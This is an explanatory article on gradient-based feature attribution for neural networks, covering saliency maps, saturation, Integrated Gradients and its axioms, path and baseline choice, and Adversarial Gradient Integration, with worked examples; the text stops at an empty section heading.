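# Accumulating gradients along paths or over volumes in feature attribution

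## Gradients, baselines and where to add gradients up

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model computes this output from a list of numbers, called features. An attribution method gives each feature another number, its attribution, which should express how much that feature mattered to the output. In an image, the features are the pixels' colour values, and people usually view the attributions as a heatmap over the picture. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the typical example of checking whether a network that predicts disease from X-rays relies on a watermark in the image.

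Many attribution methods use the network's gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. They differ mainly in where they take these gradients. Some use only the gradient at the input itself, others add up gradients along a line or curve that leads to the input, and others add them up over a whole region around it. The resulting heatmaps can differ a great deal, and they are suited to different questions.

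### The gradient and the saliency map

The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and the output is $f(x)$. A classifier has one output per class, so $f$ is the score of a single class, usually the one the network predicts. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d$ = 150,528 and each image is a point in $d$-dimensional space.

The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives at $x$. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

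Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought this idea to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ shows how important pixel $i$ is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

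The gradient takes the place of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each partial derivative, kept the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a saliency map. They also used the maps to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels. In the 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on object locations. The gradient therefore carries information about where in the image the evidence lies, but it is easy to misread.

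### Saturation

A network with one input and one unit is enough to show the first problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, the most common building block of modern image networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For $x$ below 1 the function is simply $f(x) = x$. Above 1, the ReLU returns 0 and $f$ stays at 1. Now take the input $x = 2$. The output has risen from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, and $x$ is the only thing that could have raised it. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because the function is flat there. An attribution equal to the gradient gives $x$ no credit at all.

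This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded photographs in from an all-zero image and recorded the score of the correct class as they did so. On average, the score reached 90% of its total rise after 28% of the distance in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. The full photograph therefore tends to lie well inside the flat part.

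Miglani and colleagues found that the magnitude of a saturated network's gradient stays well above zero where the score is flat, whereas the one-variable example suggests that the gradient should vanish. A flat score along the line from the all-zero image to the photograph means only that the slope *in that one direction* is close to zero. The gradient can still be large if it is nearly perpendicular to the line. A saliency map of a saturated photograph therefore contains many large values, but they have little to do with the rise that produced the score.

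The choice of output can shrink gradients further. Classifiers often use a final softmax step to turn raw scores into probabilities. If we ignore the terms for the other classes, this step multiplies the gradient of the class score by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the class. At 99% confidence, that factor is about 0.01.

### Gradients that change from one image to its twin

The second problem is that gradients are unstable. In the function above, the gradient is 1 at $x = 0.999$ and 0 at $x = 1.001$, although the two outputs differ by only 0.001. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces, of which a large network has many.

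Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that gradients can change sharply between images that look the same to a person. They moved an image in a random direction, too short a distance for a person to tell the first image from the last, and plotted the partial derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, deliberately searched for such changes and found pairs of near-identical images with the same predicted label and very different attribution maps. They explain that the gradient is perpendicular to the function's contour lines, so a small step is enough to turn it where those contours bend sharply.

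Raw saliency maps therefore look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues could not say whether the noise reflects how networks classify or something more superficial, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces the noise to the network's architecture, with ReLU networks as the main case, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) traces it to an irregular gradient field that standard training does not smooth. The gradient is the true slope of the function at that point, so in that sense the noise does belong to the model. It remains unclear whether a slope that holds only over an invisibly small distance is useful to the person asking for an explanation.

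### Baselines, paths and completeness

Both problems come from using the gradient at a single point, and the usual remedy is to add up gradients from many points. Adding them up along a path requires a starting point.

A *baseline* is a reference input $x'$ against which the method compares $x$. It should represent the absence of information, and for images people often choose solid black. But a value that seems neutral can carry information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature, where a value of 0 means the patient is dying rather than that the blood sugar is unknown.

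A *path* is a curve $\gamma(\alpha)$ through the input space that begins at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and arrives at the input when $\alpha = 1$. The *path integral* adds up gradients along it. Cut the path into small steps. At each step, multiply each partial derivative by the amount its feature has just changed, and keep a separate running total for each feature. As the steps shrink, the total for feature $i$ becomes

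$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the contributions of all the features at one step add up to the change in $f$ over that step. Adding all the steps gives the whole change from start to finish:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called *completeness*, means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, $f(x')$. When a method uses a distribution of baselines, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$. For the saturating function, the slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The attribution of $x$ is therefore 1, which equals the rise in output that the gradient at $x = 2$ does not reflect.

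Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). A straight path between them gives each feature an attribution of ½. Another path raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then raises $x_2$. While $x_1$ rises, $x_2$ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and $x_1$ receives no attribution. The output then increases from 0 to 1 as $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ receives all of it. Reversing the order gives the full attribution to $x_1$ instead. The total is 1 in all three cases, and nothing in the function itself favours one split over the others.

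### Two questions

People use attributions to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how the output's difference from a baseline divides among the features. The other is how the output changes when the input changes slightly, which is the model's *local behaviour*. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. The gradient answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", whereas a person often wants to know "what makes this image a car?"

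Even a linear model can give opposite rankings. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine that two investments grow into a total capital of

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

A spare dollar is better put into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would have supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second 10,000. The second feature therefore matters more for deciding what to do next, even though the first contributed more to the total.

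In a linear model, multiplying a feature's gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its path attribution. This conversion fails in a nonlinear model. At $x = 2$, the saturating function has a gradient of 0 because its output does not respond to small changes there, but it has a path attribution of 1 because the output rose by 1 on the way from the baseline. The attribution of 1 therefore does not mean that raising $x$ further would raise the output.

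So saturation is a defect of the gradient only when the question is about the difference from a baseline. Instability is a problem for the local question too, because that question has to specify how large a "slight" change is. Bilodeau and colleagues do this one feature at a time, by picking a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$ and asking how the model behaves while $x_j$ stays within $\delta$ of its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The answer can depend on the radius. Around $x = 2$, the saturating function is constant for any radius below 1, but with a radius of 1.5 the input can drop to 0.5, which lowers the output.

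### How little of the space a path covers

A *neighbourhood* is a region, or a probability distribution, of inputs around $x$ that has as many dimensions as the input. Examples are a ball centred on $x$ and the distribution of images produced by adding random noise to every pixel. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood picks up changes that the gradient at the centre misses. On the interval from 0.5 to 3.5, the saturating function has slope 1 on one sixth of the interval and slope 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/6.

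A path is one-dimensional, so it has zero volume in any space of two or more dimensions, and so does a collection of a few thousand paths. In the plane, a strip that reaches a distance $r$ to either side of a line segment has an area proportional to $r$, which goes to 0 as $r$ does. In $d$ dimensions, the strip becomes a tube whose volume is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, halving the radius therefore divides the volume by $2^{150{,}527}$.

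The gradients on a path include slopes in every direction, but only at points on the path. Altering the model everywhere outside a very thin tube around the path, including at almost every input close to $x$, would therefore not affect the path attributions.

A path has zero volume, so nearly all the inputs close to $x$ lie off it. This doesn't affect the total in the baseline question, which depends only on the two endpoints, but it is a real gap for the local question. Averaging over a neighbourhood addresses the gap, even though a computer can evaluate the gradient at only a finite number of points, which also have zero volume. Random points from a region estimate the average over the whole region, and more points improve the estimate, whereas more points on a path only give a more exact value for that path.

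### Where to add the gradients up

Attribution methods take five main approaches to where they add gradients up. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds them along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the input. Adversarial Gradient Integration integrates along several curved paths, which it finds by running an adversarial attack on the model, a search for small alterations to the input that change the predicted class. Other methods average the path integral over many baselines, drawn for example from the training data, or over many paths. SmoothGrad uses no baseline and averages the gradient over a neighbourhood of the input, which it samples by adding noise. In *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023), Li, Pan and colleagues object that Integrated Gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration accumulate gradients in only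 one dimension, whereas an ideal method would include every possible baseline and path. Computing all of those one by one is impossible, so they propose measuring flux instead, which is the component of the gradient that points outward through a closed surface around the input, summed over that surface.

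## Integrated Gradients and the case for one straight line

Integrated Gradients uses one baseline, one path and a short formula. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because it satisfies axioms that earlier attribution methods violate. Li and colleagues object that a line covers only one dimension of the input space. This is geometrically correct, but how much it matters depends on what a different path would change, which we can work out exactly using calculus.

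### The formula

The path is the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Feature $i$ moves along it at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, so this speed comes out of the path integral as a factor:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope with respect to feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

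$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

With a black baseline, these points are copies of the picture at increasing brightness, and each one requires a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network required 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, there are too few points. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with input 2 and baseline 0, the exact attribution is 1, while five points give 0.8 and 101 points give 0.99.

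Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in networks. In a chemistry model, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

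### Axioms and cost sharing

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on, so there is no answer key for attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that experiments could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the effects of showing the model unnatural images. They turned to axioms instead:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
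- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Linearity over models*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

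The plain gradient fails sensitivity on the saturating function. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which pass scores backwards from the output through the layers, satisfy sensitivity but fail implementation invariance. They replace slopes with finite differences, which do not generally obey the chain rule, so their results can depend on how the layers divide up the computation. Integrated Gradients uses only true gradients and satisfies all six axioms.

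The mathematics comes from economics. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide value among a continuum of players, and economists adapted it to sharing the cost of a joint project. The features correspond to the participants, the output to the total cost, and the attributions to each participant's share. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is quantity × price × exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, far more than the actual rise of 86. Integrating the slopes along the straight line from the initial to the final values gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1,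 which add up to 86.

The main alternative from cost sharing is the Shapley–Shubik method. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, credits each with the change it causes in the output, and averages the results over every possible order. It satisfies the same axioms as Integrated Gradients but requires far more computation. A 100 × 100 greyscale image has 10,000 features, so a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000 factorial orders. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that images with some pixels from the photograph and the rest black are too unlike the training data to give meaningful outputs.

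The two methods can also split the same output differently. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. For $f = x_1^{100}\,x_2$ with a baseline of zero, Shapley–Shubik again splits the output equally, whereas Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider this equal split naive because $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times and $x_2$ only once.

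### The uniqueness theorems and their repair

Sundararajan and colleagues went further and claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms. They argued first that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity over models and completeness, and second that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line satisfies symmetry. Later work found gaps in both steps.

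Sundararajan and colleagues based their claim about path methods on a theorem that Eric Friedman had proved for cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that Friedman's theorem assumes a cost that never falls when demand rises, and shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, a path on which some feature doubles back also satisfies the axioms. Such a path can give a negative attribution in a model whose output rises with every feature, which monotone paths and averages of them cannot do.

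Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that if the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution is negative. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with the original ones are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. They left open the conjecture that a similar result holds without the extra axiom if the average can also include paths that double back.

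The symmetry step fails for a simpler reason, as Lerma and Lucas showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without violating symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with *affine scale invariance*, which means that changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. Rescaling the features can turn any input and baseline that differ in every feature into (1, …, 1) and (0, …, 0), so the path must have the same shape every time, up to stretching. Symmetry makes that shape a straight line. They also proved three other characterisations, which do not assume a path at all:

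| Starting point | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Linearity over models, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Linearity over models, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
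| All baseline methods, for functions with convergent Taylor series | The straight line's split of products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

*Proportionality* applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each feature's attribution must then be proportional to its value, as when investors in a common fund share the return. *Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first feature must get at least as much attribution per unit of change. The condition in the last row makes the split of $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ into 100/101 and 1/101 a rule, and extends it to other functions by approximating them with polynomials.

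These theorems are sound, but they justify the straight line only if one accepts the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for investors than for model features, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, regard the axioms that make a method unique as irrelevant to most machine-learning applications.

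Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas note that this condition is too weak, because Cantor's continuous staircase function rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. They give a version of the theorem that applies to deep networks.

On real networks, Integrated Gradients can be undefined or unstable when the line runs along a border between two linear pieces. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the partial derivatives do not exist at any point of the line, so the attributions are undefined. All the credit goes to $x_1$ at the input (1, 0.999) and to $x_2$ at (0.999, 1), so integration does not always remove the instability of the gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the attributions change at a limited rate when the gradient does, and that ReLU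 and max functions can break this guarantee.

### Rotated coordinates

Another argument for the straight line concerns changes of axes. Pixels and blood sugar have natural axes, but the activations in a hidden layer form a vector that can be described equally well in rotated coordinates. An attribution method for such a layer should give sensible attributions in any of these coordinate systems.

We can choose coordinates so that $p$ is the distance from the baseline in the direction of the input, and $q$ is the displacement from the straight line between them in some perpendicular direction. Then $q = 0$ at both the baseline and the input. A coordinate with the same value at both ends has not contributed to the difference between them, so its attribution should be 0. Integrating along the straight line gives $q$ an attribution of 0 for every function, because $q$ stays at 0 along the whole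 line.

Any other path leaves the line and comes back. Take the function $f = -p\,q^2$, and choose $q$ to be a direction in which the path strays. The attribution of $q$ is then

$$\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}\, dq = -\int 2pq\, dq = -\int p\; d(q^2) = \int q^2\, dp$$

The last step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because $q = 0$ at both ends. On a path that is monotone in the original features, $p$ only increases, so the result is positive and $q$ receives credit for a difference it did not contribute to. Averaging over several such paths does not remove this credit, because each path's result is positive. The straight line is the only monotone path, or average of monotone paths, that is consistent under every rotation.

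This argument is strong for hidden layers, where the choice of axes is a matter of convention, but weaker for a medical model, since a doctor has no use for an attribution to a mixture of blood sugar and age.

### How the split depends on the path

For $f = x_1 x_2$, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the even split and the two all-or-nothing splits from the earlier example are not the only ones. A family of curves produces every split in between. Let the path follow $x_2 = x_1^k$ for some $k > 0$, so that $\gamma(\alpha) = (\alpha, \alpha^k)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. The attributions are therefore

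$$a_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^k\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot k\alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The two attributions add up to 1 for every $k$. The straight line is the case $k = 1$. With $k = 9$ the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, and with $k = 1/9$ they are 0.9 and 0.1. Every path is monotone, and its attributions satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity over models.

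The same calculation works for any smooth function of two features. Suppose that two monotone paths join the same endpoints, with both features rising, and that the upper one follows $x_2 = u(x_1)$ and the lower one $x_2 = l(x_1)$. On each path, the attribution of $x_1$ is the integral of $\partial f / \partial x_1$ over $x_1$. The difference is

$$a_1^{\text{upper}} - a_1^{\text{lower}} = \int \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_1, u) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_1, l)\right] dx_1 = \iint_A \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}\, dx_2\, dx_1$$

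where $A$ is the area between the two paths. The second step uses the fact that the change in a slope between $x_2 = l$ and $x_2 = u$ is the integral of that slope's derivative with respect to $x_2$. Green's theorem, which turns an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the area inside it, extends the result to paths with vertical stretches. Completeness means that the attribution of $x_2$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Sun and Sundararajan derived this relation in 2011, and Ward and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to machine-learning models.

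The mixed second derivative measures the interaction between two features, or how much the slope in one changes when the other moves. For $x_1 x_2$ it equals 1 everywhere, so switching paths shifts the attribution by the area between the paths. The area between the straight line and the curve $x_2 = x_1^k$ is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{k+1}$ when $k > 1$, which matches the attributions above.

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that, for any number of features, the attributions are independent of the path exactly when all mixed second derivatives are zero. This means that the features do not interact, and the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. These functions can be nonlinear. For example, every path gives the same attributions for $x_1^2 + \sin x_2$.

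In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece, and features interact at the borders between pieces, where the gradient jumps. For example, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes ½ to each feature, but a path that raises $x_1$ first attributes nothing to $x_1$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise.

The formula also shows why paths that double back are a problem. For $x_1 x_2$, each clockwise trip around the unit square adds 1 to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_2$. A path that circles $n$ times before taking the diagonal gives $\tfrac12 + n$ and $\tfrac12 - n$. These still sum to 1, but their magnitudes grow without bound as $n$ increases.

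### What the line leaves out

Once the baseline and the input are fixed, the straight line fully captures the total change in output and the effects that features have independently of each other. It leaves out interactions between features away from the line, which are the only reason another path could split the total differently.

Such interactions can be large. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + c\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

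from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the diagonal the two features are equal, so the squared term and its gradient are both zero. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, whatever the value of $c$. With $c = 10$, however, changing the second feature from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 10.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ an attribution of 10.5 and $x_2$ one of −9.5.

In this example, averaging over both orders also gives ½ and ½. The diagonal cuts the square into two equal triangles, so when the interaction is constant, the shifts on either side cancel. Sun and Sundararajan proved more generally that the straight line agrees with the Shapley–Shubik average over all $n!$ orders, for every pair of endpoints, exactly when the function is a sum of one-feature functions and products in which no feature appears more than once. This agreement is probably the best reason to think that one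 line is enough, but deep networks are not generally of this form.

Two paths can also give the same attributions even if the model behaves unusually between them. If the output has an isolated bump that lies entirely between the paths, the bump's mixed derivative integrates to zero, and the bump affects neither path's attributions.

People can judge this blindness very differently, as an experiment by Ward and colleagues shows. They trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, and compared a version of Integrated Gradients adapted to decision trees with the average over both feature orders. At first, both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then added 25, 100 and 200 training points spread over the whole square, while still computing attributions relative to the original 600. The average over orders came to give the first feature up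 to six times as much credit as the second, while the straight-line attributions stayed relatively stable.

Ward and colleagues take this stability as a reason to prefer the line when nothing else favours a particular path, since the line stays close to the data while the other paths cross regions where the model is extrapolating. But the extra points had also improved the model's fit to the true pattern off the diagonal, and attributions along the line barely reflected this. The stability is useful when the model's behaviour off the diagonal is arbitrary, but it is a defect for anyone who wants to know about that behaviour. The gap is more serious for the local question, to which Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem directly applies.

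### Choosing the baseline

The line also depends on its starting point, the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions sum to roughly the model's output for the input. The baseline should also carry no signal, because a slightly altered photograph of something else can score near zero too, and its contents would then affect the attributions. For images they chose a black image, noting that random noise would also qualify but that black may give cleaner edges.

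With a black baseline, a black pixel in the input has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so its attribution is exactly zero however steeply the output depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a killer whale whose black parts get no credit, and Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a blackbird by its black pixels. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. In the medical model with a baseline of zero, a fatal blood sugar reading of 0 would get no credit for a prediction of high risk.

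One can defend this as intended behaviour, since a feature that equals its "absent" value should not count as present. The argument about rotated coordinates supports the straight line with the same property, that whatever does not change gets zero attribution. A different monotone path does not help, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value cannot move along it without reversing, and so still gets zero. A dark pixel can receive credit only with another baseline, or on a path where its value moves away and comes back.

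Other baselines also have problems. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers the image that is as far as possible from the input within the valid pixel range. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but the baseline contains so much information about the original image that it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the input comes closer to representing missing information, but it favours fine detail over smooth areas, which blurring barely changes. With random noise, some pixels get little credit only because their baseline values happen to be close to their true values.

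The best baseline depends partly on the test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the score fell. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did better than most, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of each heatmap, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random noise.

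How well a baseline works also depends on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested a variant of the method on two networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Single-colour baselines gave results close to those of black. Replacing black with uniform noise reduced the overlap between heatmap and object by 31% in EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of all the baselines in ResNet101.

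*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats having to choose a baseline as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear which question the attribution answers. This only works if the comparison makes sense for the model. An average of many weather states, for example, may be a state that never occurs. Sarpong and Commey raise the same concern about the line itself. When the baseline is all zeros, the first part of the line can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Ward and colleagues' argument that the straight line stays close to the data applies when both ends are data points, which a black image usually is not.

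## Adversarial Gradient Integration and the case for paths found by the model

With Integrated Gradients, a person picks the baseline, and the path is the straight line from it to the input. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, set out to remove both choices. They saw no rigorous reason to represent the absence of signal with a black image rather than white noise, or to prefer a line that is straight only in pixel space. Their method alters the input step by step until the network predicts another class. It then uses the altered input as the baseline and follows the same steps back to the input as the path.

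### Explaining a class by its rivals

Write $p_t$ for the probability of the true class, whose prediction the method explains, and $p_c$ for the probability of a false class $c$. The probabilities sum to 1 at every input. The sum never changes, so its gradient is zero, which gives

$$\nabla p_t(x) = -\sum_{c \neq t} \nabla p_c(x)$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a small change that raises the probability of the true class lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. This doesn't hold for raw scores, which have no fixed sum.

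Pan and colleagues conclude that we can explain why a network classifies an input as a koala by explaining what separates a koala from each of the other classes. For each of those classes, they compare the input with an adversarial example, an altered version of the input that the network assigns to that class.

### The algorithm

For one false class $c$, all attributions start at zero and the current point starts at the input. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

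1. Compute the gradients of $p_c$ and $p_t$ at the current point.
2. Choose a step that moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises $p_c$:
$$d_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\right)$$
3. Add $-\dfrac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}\, d_i$ to the attribution of feature $i$, and take the step.
4. Stop when the network predicts class $c$, or after a maximum number of steps.

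The minus sign appears because the attack runs from the input to the baseline, while a path integral runs the other way. Pan and colleagues took the signed step from projected gradient descent, a standard attack, because plain gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum before it reaches the false class.

The algorithm runs once for each false class and adds up the results. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Pan and colleagues randomly sampled 20 of the 999 false ones. They argue that the comparisons overlap, since telling a Labrador from a cat uses much the same information as telling a shepherd dog from a cat. In their example, the heatmap became clearer as the sample grew from 1 class to 10 and changed little after that. With at most 20 steps per class, each image requires up to 400 steps, with two gradients computed at each step. Processing an image took about 15 seconds on a consumer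 graphics card, or less than a second with the classes run in parallel.

### Two curves worked by hand

Take a classifier with two features and three classes, whose raw scores are $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and 0. At the input (1, 0) the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The network predicts class 1. The three gradients are

$$\nabla p_1 = (0.335,\, -0.168), \quad \nabla p_2 = (-0.168,\, 0.190), \quad \nabla p_3 = (-0.168,\, -0.023)$$

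and they sum to zero, as the identity requires. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and with a tie not counting as a new prediction, the two attacks go as follows:

| Attack towards | Current point | $\nabla p_1$ | Step | Added to $a_1$ | Added to $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | (1, 0) | (0.335, −0.168) | (−0.5, +0.5) | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| Class 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.488, −0.357) | (−0.5, +0.5) | 0.244 | 0.178 |
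| Class 3 | (1, 0) | (0.335, −0.168) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.168 | −0.084 |
| Class 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.445, −0.120) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.223 | −0.060 |
| Class 3 | (0, −1) | (0.498, −0.059) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.249 | −0.030 |

The first attack ends at (0, 1) with attributions of 0.41 and 0.26. The second ends at (−0.5, −1.5) with attributions of 0.64 and −0.17. (The signs of the slopes never change in this small model, so both "curves" happen to be straight.)

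The attribution of $x_2$ changes sign because the two attacks end at different points, and the input is compared with each endpoint. Class 2 requires a high $x_2$, so the low value at the input helps to rule it out. Class 3 becomes more likely when $x_2$ falls even further, so the input's $x_2$ is high compared with that endpoint, which takes probability away from class 1. Adding the two curves gives 1.05 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_2$, which doesn't show that the two attributions of $x_2$ have opposite signs.

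Completeness holds only approximately with such large steps. The first pair of attributions sums to 0.674, while $p_1$ fell by 0.680. The second pair sums to 0.466, while $p_1$ fell by 0.527.

### What the method gains

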